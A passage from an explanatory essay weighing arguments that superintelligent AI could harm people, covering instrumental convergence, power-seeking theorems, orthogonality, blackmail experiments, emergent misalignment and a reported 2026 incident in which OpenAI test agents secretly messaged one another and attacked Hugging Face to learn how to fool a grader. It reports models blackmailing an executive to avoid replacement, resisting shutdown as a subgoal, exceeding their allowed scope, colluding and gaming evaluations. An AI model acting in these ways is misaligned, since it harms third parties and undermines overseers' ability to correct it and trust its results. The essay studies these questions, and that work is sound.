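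Peaceful trade might not save people either. Yudkowsky considered what would happen if he were wrong about local growth and many AIs improved together by exchanging discoveries. The AIs could install one another's improvements, but people could not install them in their brains. He compared humanity to a country that nobody can invest in and that cannot adopt new technology. An AI that thought thousands of times faster than a person would have little reason to spend what felt like a year explaining a problem to get a slow and probably wrong answer. People might still own land, chips or shares, and the law might protect their property, but only as long as the AIs able to change the law chose not to. With many superintelligences, premise 2 could be false because the first one would not decide the outcome by itself, but people could still depend on what the AIs as a group wanted.

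## Why an AI might act against people without hating them

Premise 3 is that the first superintelligence's aims may conflict with people's. People who take the objection seriously usually explain how this could happen without the machine being evil. Their explanation is harder to dismiss than the one in films, where the machine is evil, but it also has gaps.

### Malice, resentment and indifference

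A malicious AI would want to harm people for its own sake, like Skynet, the computer that sends killer robots after humans in the Terminator films. A resentful AI would want to harm people because of something they had done to it, like Shelley's creature after everyone has rejected it. An indifferent AI would want something else, and would harm people only because they were in its way or had something it could use.

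In most modern versions of the objection, the AI harms people because it is indifferent to them. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, reviewed the debate for policy makers and found that nearly every serious account of the singularity rejects the idea of a robot uprising. He compares the danger to how people treat animals. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon, not because anyone wants to enslave pigs. Hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without intending to. Agar (2016), in *Don’t Worry about Superintelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's well-known version, in which the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

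Predicting indifference is easier to defend because it assumes less. Someone who predicts malice has to explain where the hatred would come from, and someone who predicts resentment has to assume that the AI minds how people treat it. Indifference requires only a goal that leaves out something people care about. Even a well-meaning AI could have such a goal. Eden imagines an AI that wants people to be well but, having no grasp of freedom or autonomy, concludes that it should keep everyone on hallucinogenic drugs.

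However, indifference alone doesn't explain why an AI would come into conflict with people. A person who is indifferent to football doesn't try to close stadiums. The objection therefore also requires that the AI could end up with a wrong goal and that pursuing this goal would bring it into conflict with people.

Agar, a philosopher who thinks the danger is small, complains that pessimists often don't show that AI research is likely to produce a superintelligence with the goal of wiping people out. Bostrom's book contains many thought experiments in which a superintelligence escapes confinement, but these only support the claim that nobody could stop a superintelligence with that goal. Agar is right that these are separate claims, although an indifferent AI could be just as deadly if it had a harmless goal and getting rid of people were a step toward it.

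### Two routes to a wrong goal

The first route is a badly specified goal. People can't write down everything they care about, so they ask for something simpler, or reward it in training, and the simpler thing can differ from what they wanted. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Somebody asks a superintelligence to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible, but doesn't mention anything else they care about. Within hours it has read the medical literature and has millions of untested compounds to try. Within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to test the compounds.

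Something similar happens in small experiments. In one, researchers rewarded a simulated agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the tomatoes.

On the second route, which researchers call goal misgeneralization, the reward is right but the AI learns the wrong goal from it. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it also came to value collecting keys. In places with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, so it learned to chop as fast as possible, and in new surroundings it destroyed the forest. Human beings are a natural example. Evolution made sex pleasurable, and for most of history people who pursued the pleasure also had children. Contraception now lets people pursue it without having children.

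The two routes need different remedies. Developers can correct a bad specification by rewriting it, if they notice the mistake in time. If the specification was right but the system learned the wrong goal, rewriting the specification doesn't help, and nobody can yet reliably read a large model's goals from its internal workings to find the mistake.

Thorstad doubts that either route leads to disaster. The clearest examples come from very simple systems, and he argues that a model with broad training is less likely to make such errors, much as an experienced person is. He asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It refused, explaining that the point of a cure was to save lives and reduce suffering. It also rejected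 the plan to hoard keys, because the game gives points for opened chests.

This is a good reply to Russell's story as he told it. A superintelligence that takes every request completely literally now looks unlikely. But the conversation is weak evidence about the second route. A model that valued people's lives would have given that answer, but so would one that had learned to say whatever people approve of. The two might still behave differently elsewhere, as happened with the keys and the chests.

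Thorstad also asks how wrong an AI's goal would have to be to make it dangerous. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would have an undesirable goal, but nobody would need to fear it. He suggests two ways a goal could be wrong enough. The AI might see far too little harm in people losing control of their future, or it might value something else so highly that the gains would outweigh any such harm. Small errors are almost certain, but premise 3 requires an error of one of these two kinds.

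### The charge of anthropomorphism

Many scientists think the whole worry comes from imagining machines as people. The psychologist Steven Pinker has written that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto the concept of intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has said that AIs will have no instinct for self-preservation and no jealousy unless people build them in. Like Andreessen, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in a 2019 *Scientific American* article, "Don't Fear the Terminator", that a machine has not evolved to struggle for survival, so it could be extremely intelligent without wanting to rule anybody.

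The charge that pessimists project human motives onto machines succeeds against the fear of a malicious AI. It also weakens some of their favourite comparisons. People hunted the sea mink for its fur, which a machine without human wants would have no use for. The example shows that harm doesn't require hatred, but it doesn't show that a machine would want anything that harms people.

The charge is weaker when applied to today's AI than it was in 2016, when Eden argued that nobody needed to assume machines would spontaneously develop human traits. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of jealousy, ambition and fear of death. If a model picked up some of these traits, it would not have developed them spontaneously, and evolution would have contributed to them indirectly.

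Pessimists have a more general reply, which applies even to a machine with nothing human about it. Russell argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that even if engineers don't build in a desire to survive, a machine will acquire one as a subgoal of almost any objective, because it is hard to achieve an objective after being switched off. The machine would resist shutdown in order to complete its task, without any fear of death.

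### Why different goals could favour the same means

Russell's reply is an instance of instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent reason to use the same means. Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Bostrom gave it its standard form in 2012. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the usual examples: staying in operation, keeping the same goal and acquiring more resources all make an agent more likely to achieve almost any goal.

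An example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky shows how a harmless goal could lead to catastrophe. Someone asks a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. More computing power would improve its chances, and computers need matter and energy. People use a lot of both, and they might switch the machine off before it finishes. A machine whose only goal was the proof would therefore have a reason to turn the planet, including the people on it, into computers.

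There are exceptions, especially when an agent has to deal with others. If other agents can inspect its goals and will trade only with those they trust, it might do better by changing its goals so that it always honours its contracts. But a superintelligence strong enough to fulfil premise 2 might not need trading partners.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

A small case shows how a bias towards survival can arise without any instinct for it. An agent has to choose between two doors. Behind the first it can pick any of three outcomes, and behind the second the only outcome is shutdown. Draw the value of each of the four outcomes at random from the same range. Each is equally likely to be the best, and three of them are behind the first door. The first door is therefore the better choice with probability

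3 / (3 + 1) = ¾.

With *n* outcomes behind the first door, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is about 91 per cent for ten outcomes and 99 per cent for 99.

Counting gives the same answer. There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest value in 6 of them, and one of the other outcomes gets it in 18.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general result of this kind. They describe the world as a Markov decision process, which is a set of states and a rule for how the agent's actions move it from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. They define the agent's power in a state *s* as

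Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about later rewards, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power here means the ability to do well at a range of goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent in permanent shutdown has power ½, the average of one draw. A far-sighted agent that can choose between two permanent outcomes has power ⅔, the average of the better of two draws, and with three outcomes to choose from it has ¾.

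The proof pairs reward functions. If an assignment of values makes shutdown the best outcome in the case of the two doors, swapping shutdown's value with that of one particular outcome behind the first door makes that door the better choice. Every assignment that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying in operation, so those that favour shutdown can't be in the majority. The same argument works in any environment where one choice offers a copy of the other's options, as long as the two choices lead to separate parts of the environment. Turner and his colleagues conclude that most reward functions make it optimal for a far-sighted agent to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, a player with a randomly chosen reward function would usually do best by staying alive, even though hardly any of these functions resemble the game's real score.

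One swap guarantees only that at least half of the assignments favour staying in operation. The two-door case has three swaps, one for each outcome behind the first door, so every assignment that favours shutdown is matched with three that favour staying in operation. Turner and Tadepalli used this idea in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) to raise the guarantee to three-quarters in a toy environment. They suggest that in Pac-Man perhaps only one reward function in a million would favour dying immediately.

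### Why the theorem does not describe trained models

The theorem makes several assumptions that real AI systems don't satisfy. It assumes a finite number of states and an agent that always knows which one it is in. It also assumes that the agent acts optimally, which even superhuman systems rarely do in complicated environments. Turner and Tadepalli relax this last assumption and extend the result to many less capable kinds of decision-maker, as long as changing the agent's goal would redirect its behavior.

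The agent must also care about future rewards. If γ is 0, it considers only its next reward, and neither door has an advantage because each leads to a single state after one step. Even a far-sighted agent doesn't always do best by seeking power. Suppose a long road leads to three destinations and a shorter one leads to two of them. The long road offers more power (¾ against ⅔), but it is the better choice only when the best destination is the one the shorter road doesn't reach, which happens one time in three.

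The theorem's most important assumption is in how it defines "most". It counts every permutation of the rewards equally, as if developers chose a goal by shuffling numbers, but developers try to choose a good one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that their results don't prove that a superintelligence would seek power. In a later footnote, they add that the reward function only sometimes describes a trained agent's goals. It roughly does for a chess program rewarded for winning, but training can also produce an agent with a different goal, like the agent that collected keys.

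In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to make the theorem more applicable to trained agents. They assume that an agent has learned one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received. They then prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that in a new situation where the agent can either accept or avoid shutdown, it will probably avoid it. The result supports the worry about misgeneralization, since many different goals can fit the same training. But it depends on assumptions about which of those goals training tends to produce, and those are the hardest part to check.

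### From a useful means to a catastrophe

Even if power would help an AI achieve its goals, it may not seek power, or may not seek enough to harm anyone. Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He wants his monthly salary but has no desire to rule the world. Premise 3 requires an AI that would go as far as permanently disempowering humanity, and he argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorem shows that many intelligent agents would.

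His most inventive argument changes the theorem's environment. He replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep for ever and can move freely from one state to another. If there are a hundred dream states and three outcomes behind the first door, and values are assigned at random, Dreamland is the better choice with probability 100/103, or about 97 per cent. If the theorem predicted behaviour, developers could make a dangerous AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, which nobody believes. A clever agent would notice that the dream states are much the same and would value them alike. But once similar states no longer count separately, the original result is also in doubt, because the first door would be the better choice only half the time if its three outcomes always had equal value.

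This is a serious objection to counting states, but it doesn't apply to Minsky's machine. The machine would seek more computers because they would help it complete its task, regardless of how anyone divides up the possible futures.

Thorstad's other main argument is that someone isn't lucky to be decent just because most of the values they could have had are bad. He can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and most permutations of the values he places on these options would make him a criminal. But his upbringing didn't assign those values at random, and adding more possible crimes to the list wouldn't make him any more likely to commit one. He thinks a superintelligence with imperfect training could be decent for similar reasons. The comparison is fair, but it assumes that training resembles a reasonably good upbringing, which pessimists deny. *The Alignment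 Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how training could go wrong. An AI with a broad and mistaken goal might behave well because it expects its supervisors to penalise anything else. Rewarding its good behaviour would then strengthen the mistaken goal. This is possible, but only if the AI acquires such a goal, and some understanding of its situation, before training has given it better goals.

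Other philosophers have tested instrumental convergence more generally. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives an agent random desires and works out which choices it would tend to prefer. He finds that the agent would be biased towards leaving less to chance and, as Bostrom predicted, towards preserving its own desires. He also finds a bias towards keeping options open, but doubts that this would lead an AI to disempower people. According to Thorstad, one of Gallow's reasons is that a world with fewer agents to interact with might offer fewer options.

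In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that the claim about power contains some truth but may not predict much, because we often can't tell which of an agent's options offers more power without knowing what the agent ultimately wants. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Premise 2 describes such an agent, so anyone who accepts that premise should take instrumental convergence more seriously than someone who expects many AIs of modest power.

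Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that a rational agent need not preserve its goals. Someone who gives up the goal of learning the piano and then stops practising hasn't failed to pursue any goal she still has. That seems right about what rationality requires. But an AI that aims to prove theorems, and plans by predicting the results of its actions, may still predict that it will prove fewer if someone changes its goal tomorrow, and so prefer to prevent the change today.

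The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support the dangerous version of the argument. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. A takeover could then promote the goal of making a cup of tea by raising the chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. That gain hardly seems worth a war, unless the AI cared about nothing else and would lose almost nothing by fighting.

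The size of the goal therefore matters a great deal. A machine whose goal is to make one cup of tea can soon stop, but one whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible can always use another computer. Instrumental convergence explains why an open-ended goal could be dangerous in a very powerful AI that cared too little about people, but it gives no reason to expect that the AI will have such a goal.

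### Whether greater intelligence would bring better values

An optimist may reply that a superintelligence would be too clever to have a terrible goal. If moral realists are right that there are facts about right and wrong, a superintelligence should discover them, because it would be better than people at discovering facts. It would then see that turning people into computers is wrong, and would not do it.

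Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, sets out what this argument requires in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). There have to be moral facts, any sufficiently intelligent agent has to be able to learn them, and learning them has to compel the agent to act on them. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three claims. If each had an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be one in eight. Even if all three are true, the moral truth might be that the universe should contain as much happiness as possible, in which case a superintelligence might conclude that it ought to replace people with something happier.

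Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the opposite view, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. It descends from David Hume's eighteenth-century argument that reason serves the passions and can't produce one by itself. Russell illustrates the idea with a self-driving car. Making the car a better driver won't make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

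Pinker and LeCun rely on much the same idea when they say that a machine could be brilliant without wanting to dominate anyone. If intelligence doesn't make a machine ambitious, it is hard to see why it should make it kind. An optimist who dismisses malice because intelligence is separate from motives can't consistently promise that a more intelligent machine will be benevolent.

The orthogonality thesis has limits, however. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong form from a weak one. In the strong form, almost any combination of intelligence and goal is possible in any given environment. In the weak form, almost any combination is possible in some environment or other. The paper's counterexamples affect only the strong form. Suppose, for example, that a rich neighbour offers a machine a billion paperclips if it will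 stop wanting paperclips. A machine that wanted them badly, and was clever enough to rewrite itself, might accept. Häggström also admits that one of his arguments for the thesis is slightly circular, because it assumes that an AI could have a stable final goal, which would be false if the Tall Order were true.

More importantly, the thesis is about whether an intelligent AI could have bad goals, not how likely it is to have them. It refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees good values, but it doesn't establish whether the way developers actually build AI tends to produce good values.

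*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against the thesis on biological grounds. In living things, perception, learning and reasoning evolved together with values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The paper concludes that evolved intelligence is inherently full of values, and that an AI devoted to paperclips is highly unrealistic. This may be a good reason to doubt that a mind would ever care only about paperclips. But it offers people little reassurance, because an evolved organism's values mostly serve that organism, and a tiger's values do not protect the deer it hunts.

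As a teenager, Yudkowsky held a version of the optimistic view. He gave it up because he came to think that an AI would act on a moral discovery only if its design already made it care about morality. People sometimes treat his change of mind as evidence because he once held the optimistic view, but that evidence is only as strong as his reasons, which are essentially Hume's.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the pessimists use "intelligence" in two senses. The pessimists need general intelligence to argue that a superintelligence would escape human control. This is the broad ability that lets people think about anything, including whether their goals are worth pursuing. But when they argue that a superintelligence could have any goal, they need intelligence to be instrumental, meaning only skill at finding means to a given end. An AI with general intelligence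 might reconsider a foolish goal, while one with only instrumental intelligence might never become powerful enough to be a threat.

Häggström defends the pessimists, who have a good answer on this point. An AI could be able to think about its goals and still have no reason to change them. When people reconsider a goal, they judge it by other things they care about, such as their health or their families. An AI that cared only about paperclips could examine that goal carefully, but it would have only paperclips to judge it by. Müller and Cannon could reply that reflection can produce new concerns as well as weigh old ones. But they would then be back to claiming that understanding morality moves an agent to act on it, which they would have to defend separately.

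### Knowing what people value and caring about it

The same distinction answers an objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He thinks that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal people gave it would have to understand the problems it was causing them. Russell replies that the program may understand those problems perfectly well, but has no reason to treat them as problems if its goal leaves out what people care about. Similarly, a con man understands what his victims value and uses that knowledge to rob them.

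Brooks's point removes one version of the objection, in which a superintelligence destroys the world because it misunderstands a request. By definition, a superintelligence would understand requests at least as well as people do, and GPT-4o's answers to Thorstad suggest that much weaker systems can already work out what a request means in simple cases. The remaining worry is that an AI could understand what people want and not care about it.

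Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think this is the likely result. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare a good outcome to the prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. This is far too specific to happen unless something powerful is aiming for it, even though anybody can invent stories in which it comes true. They say that a superintelligence could steer the future in many directions, most of them bad for people, and that current methods give developers very little control over which one it takes.

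The first two claims prove less than they seem to. Almost every way of piling up bricks fails to make a house, but builders regularly make houses because they aim for one and can see when a wall is crooked. The argument therefore depends entirely on the third claim. Developers do aim for an AI that cares about people, and they correct it when it behaves badly. But they can't yet look inside it and confirm that it cares, so they have to judge by what it does, including when it believes nobody is checking.

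## What experiments and incidents show

For now, the evidence on premise 3 has to come from what models do. Before 2025, much of it came from toy agents, like the one that hoarded keys. Researchers have since given leading language models tasks that conflict with people's interests, and in July 2026 an unplanned conflict of this kind arose at OpenAI.

### The blackmail experiments

In 2025 Anthropic published tests of sixteen leading models from several developers. Each model worked as an assistant in a fictional company, with a harmless business goal and the ability to read and send email. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. The researchers applied two kinds of pressure, a threat to replace the model and a conflict between its goal and the company's new plans, and they made harmful action the only way to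 avoid replacement or achieve the goal. VentureBeat reported that leading models blackmailed the executive in 65 to 96 per cent of runs when both pressures were applied. In other scenarios models leaked defence blueprints, and in the most extreme ones they took actions that could have killed somebody.

These percentages measure how often models from rival companies chose blackmail when they had no harmless way to succeed. They don't estimate how often models blackmail people in ordinary use, where Anthropic had seen no case of it. A model with a firm rule against blackmail would have accepted failure, so training had evidently not given these models a rule that held under pressure.

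In a later attempt to reproduce the result, the models mostly refused. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) compared a prompting method meant to improve models' ethical reasoning with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The researchers rebuilt Anthropic's blackmail scenario and a second one about corporate espionage, with the same style of instructions and the same email tools. In the espionage scenario, every model clearly refused with both methods. In the blackmail scenario, the models refused or hedged, and most of the hedges were refusals cut off by lack of space. The researchers had registered in advance that a result like this would reveal nothing about their method, and they concluded that a real test would need harder, less public scenarios.

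Anthropic claims a similar change in its own models. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test. The score means little for the first of these models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone afterwards, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. The zero is more informative for newer models, but they learned from the internet after descriptions of the test had spread widely there, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

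Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a temptation very like the ones in the tests. The average rate of bad behaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. It fell to about 3 per cent when the examples included the assistant's reasoning about its values. Developers can therefore train models not to blackmail in the situations they know about.

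### Whether stories about rogue AI make models worse

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the original blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have rewarded it by mistake, or it might have generalised from training on other tasks. They now mostly favour the third, that the safety training had a gap, where the model fell back on what it had learned from the general text it was trained on. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training was chat, with no examples of the model using tools such as email. They suggest that the model treated a melodramatic prompt as the opening of a story and continued it as stories about AI usually go. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company more bluntly blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

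If Anthropic is right, the Frankenstein story helps cause what it predicts. Two findings fit this explanation. In a test where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the prompt gave it another name, as if it were playing a character, although it still behaved badly quite often under its own name. When Anthropic trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about the character it wants Claude to have, the model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. However, neither finding shows that science fiction caused the blackmail, and good stories might improve a model whatever had made it behave badly.

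Testing whether the bad stories matter requires removing them and training the model again. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and varied only the text about AI. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as the computer HAL 9000, and replaced about 9 per cent of the documents. They trained the last two on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent artificial documents, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

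The researchers then put the models through 4,174 imaginary situations, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The artificial documents covered about two-thirds of the situations, so the researchers could see whether any effect spread to the rest. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

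| What the model read | Situations that the added documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence so far that what people write about AI makes models worse, because misaligned choices fell by 14 and 18 points when that writing was removed. But choosing at random would produce misaligned choices half the time, so the model trained on ordinary text, at 45 per cent, was close to having no preference. Adding millions of documents about treacherous AIs only raised the rate to about 50 per cent and had no effect in the other situations. Training on documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, because it produced a clear preference that extended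 to situations not covered in those documents.

The experiment also doesn't show whether fiction or research did the damage, because the filter removed novels and films about rogue AI along with technical papers about how an AI might deceive its makers. If the papers were responsible, people who warn about the danger have slightly increased it.

After ordinary safety training, the ranking changed. The model that had read about badly behaved AIs now chose better than the one that had read ordinary text, but worse than the one that had read about well-behaved AIs. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train out later, though they also found that some ways of adding such documents did lasting harm. The documents about well-behaved AIs still helped after safety training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read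 them chose badly 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model that had read ordinary text. These are small models answering multiple-choice questions, and a larger one acting on its own might behave differently.

So fiction is probably a weak cause, and the remedy seems to be to add good stories, which is much easier than removing bad ones. This favours the optimists, because models' imitation of villains would be an accident of their training data. But it doesn't refute premise 3, because a superintelligence that imitated a villain would do as much harm as a real one, and Minsky's machine would not need to be trained on stories to seek more computers for its proof.

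### How narrow training can spread

A small amount of further training on one kind of bad behaviour can also cause other kinds. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. Afterwards, when asked about things unrelated to code, it sometimes recommended that AIs enslave people or gave dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. A comparison model was trained on the same sort of code, but in its examples the user had asked for the flaws for a computer security class. That model stayed normal, so the other bad behaviour came from the apparent intention to harm the user, not from the flawed code itself.

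Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* as broad but uneven, because a model trained this way answers some questions far worse than others. They tried several training schedules but found no convincing case of a model learning the narrow behaviour equally well without the broad effect. They could partly predict which questions the model would answer badly by looking at its internal activity before the narrow training began. The training also changed that activity in similar ways for the training examples and the unrelated questions, which suggests that both draw on something the model already had.

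This fits poorly with a simple picture of premise 3 in which an AI picks up one stray goal, such as collecting keys, and is otherwise fine. A model's traits seem to be linked, so a developer who accidentally rewards a small vice may get several larger ones. These links could also help people, as they did when stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail even though none of the stories were about blackmail.

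### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran the models as agents, meaning copies that work through a long task on their own. OpenAI says it had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would show the models' real abilities. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were told that they would fail if they used any other method. Nobody asked them to do anything to Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets.

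The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the practice programs can't be broken in the specified way, which they had not intended. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, gaining control of some of its systems and copying private code. Around 95 per cent of these agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale to the public.

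Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to find out why the agents had done it. Their account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on the messages and on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning that the agents wrote out before they acted. METR relies on this text when it describes what an agent believed or wanted.

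The agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automatic scorer to check their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had used the wrong method, so they didn't hand the flags in. Instead they looked for a way to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have received full marks for the flags they already had.

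Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were looking for the answers to the test. METR found that this was usually a secondary aim. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, 66 in gaining wider access to computers and 21 in helping the other agents (most had several aims). An AI classified the agents' aims and the investigators had no time to check its work closely, so the figures are approximate.

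Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One acknowledged that attacking outside systems went beyond the task, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But another agent that came across the attack judged it malicious and did not join, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it would have meant manipulating a person. METR found between three and six agents that considered warning people, but none that did.

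The 700 agents that joined were at most a few per cent of all those OpenAI launched. But of the 533 that had been reading the messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part. These 533 were not a random sample, because agents usually found the messages while looking for a way to cheat. The high figure may therefore reflect their situation as much as the influence of other agents.

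The incident agrees with one half of instrumental convergence better than with the other. Agents with many different tasks ended up pursuing the same means, chiefly more access and more information about the scorer. Self-preservation hardly appeared. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably wreck their own runs, so that the rest could learn from the result, and in one case another agent gave the go-ahead on condition that the volunteer would accept "permadeath". Some of these volunteers thought they had already lost their chance of passing, which made the sacrifice cheap. (Experiments on shutdown test self-preservation more directly.)

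Other developers besides OpenAI have had such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR also mentions that other companies' agents have improvised places to exchange messages. We can't tell from the count how common such behaviour is, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. The incidents also vary in severity, since faking a result is much less serious than attacking a company.

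### What the attack is evidence of

OpenAI describes the attack as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it had behaved rather cautiously while it mapped out what it could do. OpenAI and Carreira are probably right that there was no malice. Fortune also suggested that the AI hadn't known it was hacking, but the transcripts contradict this.

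One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one. A reader replied that the system may simply be trying very hard to finish its task, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator can help it do so. This explanation is almost the same as the modern Frankenstein objection, though people sometimes offer it as a more sober alternative. Omohundro and Bostrom never said that a machine would need to hate anyone to be dangerous, and the machine in Minsky's example is also just trying to finish its task.

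The attack therefore supports part of premise 3. It shows that capable models can pursue a goal against their instructions and harm a stranger in the process, even after writing that they shouldn't. It is much weaker evidence that an AI would have a goal large enough to be worth disempowering humanity for, since these agents were trying to pass a test. METR didn't investigate whether they would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

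A third reading is that OpenAI was at fault. It gave the agents impossible tasks and switched off safeguards. It had also trained the research model during weeks when agents were already exchanging unauthorised messages, so the model may have learned the habit then. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to work together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed several warning signs. On this view, the test was badly designed, and explaining the result in terms of motives and peers wrongly suggests that the agents rebelled.

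All of this is true, and OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. However, the faults explain why the agents were able to attack someone better than they explain why so many did. Impossible tasks also occur outside hacking tests. In May, an agent in an ordinary training run needed a protein database that it couldn't reach, and it left a note asking other agents to upload the file. That was harmless, but the agent responded to an impossible task in the same way, and customers will ask for impossible things too. A fault in training doesn't count against premise 3 either, because pessimists expect the wrong goals to come from training. OpenAI calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

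### Contrived scenarios and missing controls

Some AI researchers also object to describing AI in human terms. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), written at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers too readily saw human traits in their animals, relied on anecdotes and had no strong theory to guide them. Nim, one of the best-known chimpanzees, seemed to be making sentences in sign language until a study of the films showed that he was often repeating what his teachers had just signed.

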